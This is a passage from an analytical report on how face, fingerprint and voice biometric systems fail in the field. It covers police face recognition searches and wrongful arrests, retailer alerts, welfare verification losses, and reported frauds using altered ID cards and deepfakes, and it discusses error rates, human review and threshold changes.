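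It is unclear how many searches lacked a review. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, first attributed about 26,000 analyses in 2025 to the Intelligence Division. Five days later, a second CaraComp article attributed them to another unit, the Facial Identification Section, but still counted about 8,700 unreviewed searches by the Intelligence Division. The 8,700 figure is about a third of 26,000, so it is probably wrong if the two units' searches are separate.

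A match can still be right when the search lacked approval. Searching with a photograph of a lookalike is a more serious fault, because the software then looks for people who resemble the lookalike instead of the suspect. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University, describes how New York detectives thought a shoplifter looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, searched with Harrelson's picture and arrested a man from the results. No published error rate covers such a search, because in every test the search image shows the person being sought.

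The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, had already complained about the Intelligence Division. It alleged that an intelligence unit had produced matches after the main unit failed to, without keeping proper records. Repeated searching increases the risk of a false match. Suppose five galleries are searched, the suspect is in none of them, and each search has a 5% chance of returning a stranger. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one returns a stranger is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. An inspector who sees only the last search would greatly underestimate this risk.

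Some searches may not appear in the department's records. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes the arrest of Zuhdi Ahmed, a student whom police identified from pictures of his high school formal, a school play and his graduation. None of these pictures belonged to the permitted gallery, so the search broke the rules whether or not the match was correct. The city's fire department had run the search for a detective, so even a complete log of the NYPD's own software might have omitted it. A judge dismissed the case two months after the arrest.

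The inspector general can recommend changes but has had little success. In 2022, the office could not audit the search process, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The Daily Dot reports that the department later rejected 14 of 15 recommendations on surveillance technology, including two on how it used and audited face recognition. The department says it is reviewing the new report.

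### Leads treated as evidence in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. A retrospective search compares a stored image, such as a still from a security camera, with a database. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341 searches in its account of a recent inspection.

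The government requested that inspection after the National Physical Laboratory found the demographic differences in the Police National Database's algorithm. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, a government summary of the laboratory's test, reports that the police are confident that existing training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The argument is that a trained person will notice when the software suggests the wrong face.

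Findings published by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary on 11 November 2026 weaken this argument. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in The Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that search results "were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

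The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Someone whose photograph should have been deleted can still become a suspect if the software wrongly matches it to a picture of someone else.

Phrases such as "some investigators" show that the safeguards failed, but not how often. Even so, the findings show that human checks do not reliably remove the algorithm's errors. In 2025, the same inspectorate had encouraged more searches, recommending that forces check images against the Police National Database and other relevant databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches will solve more crimes, but will also give the same investigators more wrong candidates to check.

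Police chiefs had also raised the threshold to try to reduce the bias. They reversed this decision a month later, after forces complained about losing leads, The Guardian reported in December 2025. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. To judge whether the reversal was reasonable, an inspector would need to know how many of the lost possible matches were correct.

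### What the data regulator was not told

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in December 2025, when the government published the laboratory's results. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO was already auditing police use of face recognition.

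The ICO published a summary of its first audit, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025 (ICO, 2025). Audits of Essex Police and Leicestershire Police followed (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). By August 2026, the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. The ICO told forces to document whose data they use and who they share it with, obtain images from appropriate sources, delete them on time, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

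Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches. This may be because a live deployment is a planned event with a small team and a published record, whereas investigators can request hundreds of thousands of retrospective searches from their desks.

These audits examine whether forces comply with data protection law, but a force can document its searches perfectly and still use an algorithm that makes many errors. The public also learns little about individual faults. Computer Weekly reports that the summary of the first audit gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but not what the forces had done wrong. The ICO can demand documents, but it may not ask for a test's results if it does not know that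 the test exists.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans on 4 November for an independent watchdog to oversee police use of such technologies. A duty to send the watchdog every test result would address the problem Keaney described.

### What the Holyhead log can show

British authorities publish logs of some live deployments, in which a camera compares passing faces with a watchlist. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* covers the port of Holyhead in Wales, including some later deployments there. All of them used a threshold of 0.64. The table groups its entries by period:

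| Period | People on watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Arrests or other disposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | About 4,867 | 5,474 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 6,535 | 2,752 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first period, the camera recorded 2,038 faces without a false alert. By the rule of 3, the true rate of false alerts was probably no more than 0.15%, or one in 680 faces. Each face went through 1,942 comparisons, so the FMR was probably at most about one in 1.3 million. Both limits assume independent observations, but the camera may have counted some passengers more than once.

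The log doesn't record the people the software misses. It would show zero alerts if nobody on the watchlist took the ferry, and also if ten listed people did and the software missed them all. If one listed person passed a system that finds 80% of them, there would still be a 20% chance of no alert. The operator could measure the miss rate by adding staff members to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera, but the log has no column for such tests.

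The February entries are also inconsistent. On two occasions, the log lists an intervention after a correct alert and an arrest or disposal, but zero alerts. Perhaps someone forgot to enter the alerts, or officers acted for another reason and used the wrong column. An inspector could settle this by comparing the log with the software's own records. Without those records, readers of the published log can't be sure that the zeros in its alert columns are correct.

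Larger deployments produce enough alerts to calculate an error rate, but the rate depends on the denominator. In 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests, according to POST. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding how firmly to treat someone the system has just flagged. POST gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which counts false alerts as a share of the roughly three million faces scanned and is the risk for someone walking past the camera.

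Neither figure applies to retrospective searches. A live system usually compares reasonably clear faces with photographs of a few thousand people, while an investigator may search millions of custody photographs with one poor image. The Welsh police said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and that there had been no false alerts for several years. Officers can check a live alert within minutes by asking the person for identification, but a wrong candidate from a retrospective search may remain a suspect for months.

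### How well people check proposed matches

Police forces rely on human reviewers to catch false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well untrained people do this. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people. From the pairs of different people that each algorithm scored as similar, they took the three highest-scoring pairs in each of three score ranges. For each algorithm, they also added three pairs that each showed one person.

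The 801 volunteers each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same, and did not see the algorithm's decision. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection of the match:

| Score range, by the FMR of its two thresholds | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
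|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Sensitivity measures how well reviewers distinguish the two kinds of pair:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they would also have rejected a third of the correct results.

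A strict threshold removes the false matches that people find easiest to spot and leaves the ones that look most alike. Edakoth and colleagues' figures show that detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79% at stricter settings, while the share accepted more than doubled. They write that detection fell by more than half, which does not match these figures.

A stricter threshold still prevents most of the errors, although each remaining false match is more likely to get past the reviewer, so making the reviewers' work easier is not a reason to loosen it. Suppose the software makes ten million comparisons between different people. At an FMR of one in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers accept about 880 of them if the rates in the table apply. At one in 100,000, it produces 100, and reviewers accept roughly 20 to 30.

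The reviewers did better with some algorithms than with others. In the highest range, the reported statistics imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms and 29% from a third. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider this difference when choosing a product. But each figure is based on three pairs of faces, and some pairs appeared in more than one algorithm's set. Because 200 people judged the same three pairs, the results are precise for those pairs, but one unusually good lookalike could change an algorithm's ranking. The overall decline is more convincing because all four algorithms showed it.

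Police reviewers usually work with worse pictures and much larger galleries, which contain closer lookalikes, and they often have to choose from a list of candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues tested that task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using lists of eight. Students made errors on about half of the lists, and passport officers who used such software daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Training and selection can therefore help, but ordinary experience with the software may not.

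Real reviewers also usually know what the software has suggested. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate the similarity of face pairs. Some saw a label with a "same" or "different" judgment attributed to a computer or a person. The labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of the source. Volunteers distinguished the pairs as well with labels as without them, but a "same" label made them more willing to accept a match.

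In the highest range in the table, reviewers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones. If a label made them more lenient by half a standard deviation, with d′ unchanged at 1.24, they would accept about 83% of true matches and 38% of false ones. These last two figures are estimates that combine two experiments, not measured rates. They suggest that 21% may be too low for reviewers who see the software's answer, especially since three-quarters of the pairs in the experiment were false matches, which may have made the volunteers suspicious.

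A second reviewer will not necessarily solve the problem. If two people each accepted 21% of false matches independently, only 4.4% would get past both. But lookalikes that fool one reviewer tend to fool others, and a supervisor who sees the analyst's conclusion is not deciding independently.

### Two arrests after a photo line-up

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a database with a dim still from the shop's security video, and an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth in the results. Human review, the first check, failed to rule out Williams, who was not the thief. The analyst judged his photograph the best match and sent it to the Detroit police as a lead.

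A witness was supposed to provide the second check. A detective showed Williams's photograph, along with those of five other men, to a security contractor for the shop who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant. The detectives had not established where Williams was on the day of the theft, but in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

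The contractor's choice looked like independent evidence but added little, because it was based on the same video as the first identification. The software had searched for a face that resembled the man in the video, and an analyst had picked one. Anyone who then compared the line-up with the video was likely to choose the same face, even if it belonged to the wrong man.

The New York police made a similar mistake in 2025, even though the witness had seen the man in person. A woman reported that a delivery worker had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. According to The New York Times, the software returned six candidates from a grainy video image, and an analyst selected Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case. The search result came with a warning that it did not justify an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked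 him.

Basic facts should have stopped the case at this point. Police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, as Williams later told CBS New York, and he is 6 feet 2. They arrested him in April and held him for two days. His phone records placed him miles away, but prosecutors continued the case after his lawyer presented the evidence, according to The Chief. They eventually dropped the case. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) cited his case in its request for an inspection.

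The warning had no effect because the detective complied with it only in form. He arrested Robert Williams on the basis of an identification, but the search had produced that identification. Detroit closed this gap in its 2024 settlement with Williams, which requires police to find other evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold a line-up based on a face recognition lead. Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrong arrest, but nine are too few to show whether each search has become less likely to lead to one.

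### Rite Aid's alerts

Shops that use face recognition are subject to fewer checks than the police. The best-documented case is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to recognise suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described the system in a complaint in December 2023. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations and settled the case, so no court tested them.

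According to the FTC, the failures began with the gallery. Staff enrolled tens of thousands of people, often with poor-quality pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and one supplier's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty of accurate results.

When the software found a match, it sent an alert to staff phones. Employees generally could not see the similarity score, so a borderline match looked the same as a strong one. The company instructed them to watch the customer, ask him to leave or call the police, depending on the alert. Many had little training in checking matches, and they had to decide while the customer was still in the shop. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

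Finally, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not systematically track false alerts or remove the pictures that caused them. One picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. No one person could have made all those visits, so nearly all the alerts must have been false. An employee could have counted the alerts for each enrolled picture and looked at where they occurred to discover this, without checking any customer's identity. The picture is an extreme example of a "lamb", a reference that many strangers falsely match.

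The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. The company must test any later system, notify customers and investigate their complaints. Without notice, a wrongly accused customer may never learn that software was involved.

### Why known cases have no denominator

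The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications by face recognition in the United States, according to CaraComp. In New York alone, the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests over five years, and Detroit has had three. Together, these arrests bring the national total to at least ten, and each count includes only the cases that the people counting could confirm.

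There is no public count of arrests that followed a face recognition lead, so the share that were wrongful can't be calculated. Dividing New York's seven wrongful arrests by five years of searches, at 26,000 a year, gives about one per 19,000 searches. This understates how often an arrest is wrong, because many searches return nobody useful or lead to no arrest.

The numerator is also incomplete, because a defendant may not know that police used face recognition, especially if the file mentions only the witness who picked him from a line-up. A wrongly matched person with no alibi may accept a plea bargain. Others convince the officer at the door that there has been a mistake, so they are not arrested and don't appear in arrest counts. Legal Aid sees only its own clients, and journalists tend to hear about cases with clear proof of innocence, such as phone records from another place.

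Police departments could collect the missing figures, but the NYPD may have stopped tracking the accuracy of face recognition in 2015 after finding too many errors. Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which both campaign for a ban, reported this after obtaining more than 2,700 of the department's documents in a lawsuit.

Six of the Innocence Project's seven cases involved Black people. This fits the higher false positive rates that laboratories have found for some groups, but it does not show how much greater the risk is, because police may also search more often for Black suspects, and Black people may be more numerous in the galleries. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know the race of everyone the searches suggested, including people investigators ruled out without an arrest.

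## Refused users and impersonators: field studies and reported cases

A login error may leave much less evidence than a wrongful arrest, which leaves a police record even if nobody counts such cases reliably. Customers who are wrongly refused know it at once and may complain, use the fallback login method or give up. When an impersonator gets in, the log shows an ordinary successful login, and the account holder may find out only when money is missing.

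In an invented example, a bank handles a million logins by genuine customers and 1,000 attempts by impersonators with good fakes. The system wrongly refuses 2% of the customers and wrongly accepts 5% of the impersonators:

| | Genuine customers | Impersonators |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20,000 | 950 |
| Accepted | 980,000 | 50 |

If the bank investigates 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, about 955 will involve genuine customers. It has a 95% chance of finding no impersonators in a random sample of 1,000 acceptances, because only about one acceptance in 19,600 is fraudulent.

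Refusals can also go unrecorded. Someone who gives up halfway may leave only an unfinished session, and someone who has heard that the machine never works may not try at all. Researchers have to ask these people directly in order to count them.

### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

The strongest field evidence comes from India's Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised grain through local ration shops. Shopkeepers can steal grain by recording sales that never took place. To prevent this, the state of Jharkhand introduced fingerprint readers. A household must first link its ration card to a number in Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity scheme. At the shop, a member of the household puts a finger on the reader, and the system compares the print with the one stored under her Aadhaar number.

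Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change by randomising the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million recipients, introduced the readers. They then surveyed households in areas with and without the check, so they could also count people who had given up without complaining.

On its own, the check did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. This is unsurprising, because a fingerprint shows that somebody from the household came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home, so a shopkeeper can still hand over less than he records. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10% less.

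Theft fell after the state began using the readers' records in 2017 to decide how much grain to send. If a shop still had stock according to the records, the state sent it less. Shops that no longer had the grain could not give everyone a full ration, so recipients bore part of the cut. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state did not randomise the change in how it set deliveries, so the evidence for that change's effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the readers alone.

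These losses are not a false non-match rate, because a household could also lose its ration if it had no linked number or if its shop had run out of grain. A more accurate fingerprint reader would not have helped in either case. In a review of their research on Indian welfare programmes, Muralidharan and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric smartcards reduced theft from wages and pensions without reducing access. Officials there had continued to pay people who did not have a card.

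### Claimants, couriers and bank customers

Face checks have also delayed benefits in the United States. During the pandemic, at least 25 state agencies hired the company ID.me to verify people online, mostly for unemployment benefits. ID.me told congressional investigators that its automated face check had failed to verify 10% to 15% of users, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). Four of the five products in the GSA's trial refused a similar share of genuine volunteers, but ID.me's figure may include fraudsters the check correctly rejected.

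ID.me sent these users to a video call with its staff. In April 2021, the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of 21 states and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. The company had stopped offering appointments because it thought they were "hindering efficiency". Long waits are especially hard for people who rely on a shared computer in a public library. In New Jersey, where another company also offered in-person verification, the average wait was six minutes. One state is not enough evidence to prove that the in-person option kept waits short, but the comparison suggests that the fallback process affected claimants at least as much as the face check's error rate did.

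Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had delivered food for Uber Eats since 2019 and repeatedly had trouble with the selfie checks in its app, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* describes. Uber removed him from the app in 2021 because of "continued mismatches", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. The commission, Britain's equality watchdog, helped fund his legal case.

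Uber said its process includes "robust human review", but any such review did not prevent Manjang's removal. BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he later got his account back and was still working for Uber Eats when the case ended.

Manjang filed a claim for race discrimination in October 2021. Uber tried to have it struck out, but the judge refused, and the tribunal planned a 17-day hearing for 2024, according to Personnel Today. The parties settled before the hearing, so no court decided whether the software had failed to recognise him or whether his race played a part. One courier's experience also cannot show how often the check fails for others. Few such claims get this far. According to slides from the Discrimination Law Association, claimants may need data scientists as expert witnesses, and employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner.

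The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, has heard several complaints from bank customers who could not use a biometric check or did not want to. In a 2026 decision, *DRN-6253088*, Halifax had told a customer that he was not eligible for voice recognition, without saying why. The ombudsman accepted this, noting that the technology does not suit everyone and that the bank offered other security measures.

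A Monzo customer who refused to record a selfie video could not regain full access to his account, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5945306*. In the Service's *DRN-5929733*, a customer complained that the bank first direct would not let him bypass its voice recognition, which he considered discriminatory. The ombudsman's investigator did not recommend upholding either complaint. Neither customer would be counted in a false non-match rate, because neither dispute was about a failed comparison.

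### Altered identity cards at Hong Kong banks

AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring, opening bank accounts* (2025) reproduces a newspaper report of a fraud against face checks. Police said a group had used at least 21 lost identity cards to make 44 online applications for bank accounts, 30 of which succeeded. The case became public in April 2025, when officers arrested eight people during a crackdown on scams and money laundering.

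In half of the successful applications, the group had used artificial intelligence to merge a fraudster's face with the portrait on the card. In the other half, it had replaced the portrait with the fraudster's photo. The fraudster then submitted a selfie. When the portrait had been replaced, the card and the selfie showed the same man, so the failure was in the check for altered cards. That check was also the weakest part of the systems that DHS tested.

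The banks also had no independent photograph to compare. A technology expert told the South China Morning Post that banks do not hold identity data for all residents, so a false card can pass if its details and portrait match the application.

Police broke up another group that October. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it had combined its members' facial features with the portraits on lost cards, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). The Hong Kong Government's *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public* reports that the group opened 19 accounts and applied for loans and credit cards worth about HK$220,000.

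The success rate of 30 in 44 does not show how often such frauds usually work, because it comes from a group that police caught. A more careful group might succeed more often and go undetected. The owner of a lost card may not notice the fraud either. If she has never been a customer of the bank, she gets no statements from it, and she may learn of the account opened in her name only when a lender demands money.

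### Hijacked government accounts

In Brazil, criminals took over existing accounts on gov.br, the login for the federal government's online services. According to a summary by Brownpipe, the Federal Police launched Operation Face Off on 13 May 2025 against a group that had imitated other people's faces to pass the biometric check. Officers had five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025) reports that the group entered about 3,000 accounts, using methods that included deepfakes (fake images or video made with artificial intelligence), simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks.

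Of these cases, this is the clearest apparent failure of the liveness check itself. But the total of 3,000 does not show how often each method worked or how many attempts the system stopped. Both accounts are also secondary, one a short blog post and the other a newspaper column.

Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* reports that an unnamed entity flagged many suspicious accounts at Login.gov in the United States. The accounts had already passed the identity check, and the service's own anti-fraud team then confirmed signs of fraud. The General Services Administration blacked out the fraudsters' methods in the document that disclosed the problem, so the public cannot tell whether they fooled a face matcher, used false documents or found a way around both. The case shows that a fraudulent account that passes the identity check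 may be discovered only when somebody examines what it does afterwards.

### Cloned voices

Reports of voice fraud often group together cases where a cloned voice deceives a person and cases where it deceives a voice matcher. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American bankers' magazine, criminals use synthetic voices to take over bank accounts, and banks are exploring tools that detect generated speech during a call. In the better-documented cases, the voice deceived a person.

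Delhi police said that a gang had cloned the voice of a Mumbai company's managing director and phoned a senior colleague to demand urgent transfers. The Logical Indian's *Delhi Gang Reportedly Uses AI Voice Cloning To Imitate Mumbai MD* reports that the company lost more than 100 million rupees and that the fraud came to light when police detained a suspect. The Hong Kong Government describes a larger fraud from January 2024, in which a fake, pre-recorded video conference led an employee to transfer about HK$200 million. In both cases, the fraudsters deceived an employee rather than a biometric system.

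A biometric check can be blamed for fraud without evidence that it failed. A Santander customer learned from an alert that someone had changed the phone number on his account, and he later found credit card payments he had not made. He told the ombudsman that, according to the bank, the person who called to change the number had passed its voice recognition. The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-4960853* found that the bank's evidence did not show this. The caller already knew personal details and used them to answer the security questions.

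None of these cases shows a cloned voice getting past a bank's voice matcher. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a bank whose matcher accepted a clone would record the caller as a genuine customer.

### When a successful check counts against the customer

A customer who disputes a payment may have to challenge the bank's authentication log. British rules treat a payment as unauthorised unless the bank can show that the customer consented, and the ombudsman decides whose account is more likely to be true. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5330061*, a man said that a thief had stolen his phone and used his Santander app to send money to a cryptocurrency platform. Santander replied that someone had approved the payments with biometrics and that nobody had registered new biometrics.

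An investigator first sided with the customer because a thief could have watched him draw his unlock pattern. The ombudsman overruled the investigator in 2025, noting that the first payment came before any of the dates the customer had given for the theft. The ombudsman added that he would probably have reached the same conclusion even if the dates had been consistent, because the biometrics had not changed.

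The argument about dates is strong, but the one about biometrics is weaker. Unchanged biometrics suggest that no thief added his own face or fingerprint, but they do not rule out a fake that matched the customer's enrolled biometric, or a thief who used the unlock pattern if the app accepted it instead. An unchanged Face ID also counted against a Revolut customer in Dobson (*DRN-6210846*), a 2026 decision.

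TLW Solicitors, a law firm, describes another Revolut case in which an ombudsman gave more weight to the customer's testimony than to the technical evidence.

Sometimes a suspected failure cannot be confirmed. BBC's *I lost £165k to fraud in an hour* describes a Revolut customer from whose account 137 payments were made to three new payees within an hour. Revolut asks for a selfie when someone sets up an account on a new device, and the customer said he had not provided one. When he asked to see the picture, the company eventually told him it had not stored it. He believes the criminals bypassed the face check, but without the picture neither he nor Revolut can prove what they did. When the BBC later investigated the apparent weakness, it seemed to have been fixed.

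### How reported failures compare with laboratory tests

Laboratory tests cover some of these failures well and others not at all:

| Reported failure | Closest laboratory test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Households without a linked identity number | None | Faults in official records |
| Claimants sent to a video call | Refusals in a trial of the whole product | The queue for the fallback |
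| Mismatches that cost a courier his work | False non-match rate | Repeated errors for one person, and the employer's response |
| A fraudster's portrait on a lost card | Document false accept rate | Whether the bank can check official records |
| Masks and simulated video | Presentation attack and injection tests | Methods the laboratory did not try |
| Correct answers to security questions | None | The route around the biometric check |

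No source attributes any of these frauds to an accidental false match, which is the error the false match rate measures. The fraudsters in Hong Kong changed the reference picture, and those in Brazil imitated the victim. Accidental false matches may happen unnoticed, because a man who unlocks his brother's account by chance and takes nothing will not appear in a police report.

The reported methods also differ from the attacks in which researchers optimise tiny changes to pixels. The Hong Kong groups needed only lost cards and face-editing software. A developer setting priorities from these cases would start with document checks and the fallback, but police reports may miss more sophisticated attacks that leave fewer traces.

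### Which cases become known

The number of reported impersonations depends on how well operators look for them. Suppose one bank suffers 100 successful impersonations and discovers 80, while another suffers 400 and discovers 40. The first will report twice as many cases, although it suffered a quarter as many impersonations.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, reported an improvement of this kind in *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025). It says that banks with new detection tools and related practices became better at spotting advanced live deepfakes, by "more than 95% in number". If this means they caught nearly twice as many, the tools may have improved, attacks may have become more common, or both. The figure does not show how many attacks the banks still miss. The banks passed the cases they found to the police, so better detection would also raise the number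 of cases police know about.

Authorities do not always sort the cases they know about. According to the Hong Kong Government, the police do not keep a breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities, and neither the HKMA nor the credit agencies keep statistics on suspected identity theft that affects credit records. A count could therefore put the police's first detected case of face-swapping, from 2023, in the same category as the use of a stolen card at a branch. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group in that case opened 54 bank accounts and made up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders granted four.

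Ombudsman decisions are another selective sample. Customers whose banks refund them promptly have little reason to complain, and a complaint doesn't need an ombudsman's decision if both sides accept the investigator's view, so published decisions overrepresent cases with conflicting evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4801217*, for instance, a Revolut customer who had once given selfies to scammers wondered whether the scammers had used them to enter his account, but the investigator found that the payments came from the customer's own device.

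Weak estimates of fraud can spread when nobody can count the successful cases. In June 2021, ID.me's chief executive said that the United States had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims. The Labor Department's inspector general later identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud from claims data, about a ninth as much. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reports that ID.me could not supply a method for its figure. One of the sources the company offered in support was a Heritage Foundation estimate of $357 billion, which had relied on ID.me's own number.

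## Changes that reduce errors and what developers need to make them

Many fixes to a biometric system reduce one kind of error and increase another, so a developer has to measure both errors before and after a change. Operators seldom publish such comparisons. British police published nothing when they changed the threshold of their national database search in 2024, but internal documents later revealed part of the effect.

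### The British threshold change and its reversal

The Home Office received the National Physical Laboratory's first findings of possible bias in March 2024, a Home Office minister told Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation based on police documents, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups, but reversed the order a month later.

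At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, about 10,500 fewer searches a month would have given investigators a possible match to follow up.

Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council accepted that the change had reduced bias by race, age and sex, but concluded that it had harmed police work too much. The Home Office argues that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

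Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and said wrong matches also waste police time. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence against his concerns because, as Wilding and Boffey note, nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Inspectors later found that some officers relied too heavily on the results.

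The dispute depends on how many of the lost possible matches were correct, which neither side has shown. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of mated searches that returned the right person from 99.0% to 91.9%. If the police made the same change and their images behaved like the laboratory's, at most about 15% of their searches can have returned the right person before the change, since only 14% still returned anyone after it. At that upper limit, the police would have lost the right person in about 1% of searches and only wrong candidates in another 41%.

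Police images are often much worse than those used in the laboratory. The right person may score well below 0.9 in a blurred picture, so the higher threshold could have removed many useful leads. The forces' complaint fits this, although a lead that seems promising can still be wrong.

The police could have investigated this without losing any leads. They could have kept the lower threshold for a few months, recorded which candidates also passed the higher one, and compared how often other evidence later confirmed those candidates and the ones that passed only the lower threshold. They could also have tried a threshold in between. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 reduced the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the overall rate of missed matches rose from 1.0% to 2.6%.

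The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold. The government's *Summary* states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, this rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. CaraComp reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, more than the 56% before the change, though the two figures may not count searches in the same way.

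### Newer software and the buyers who keep old versions

A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once. When the laboratory's report came out in December 2025, the police database still used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020. Cognitec was already selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's demographic tests, Cognitec's false match rate (FMR) was highest for West African women aged 65 and over. The rate for this group fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024.

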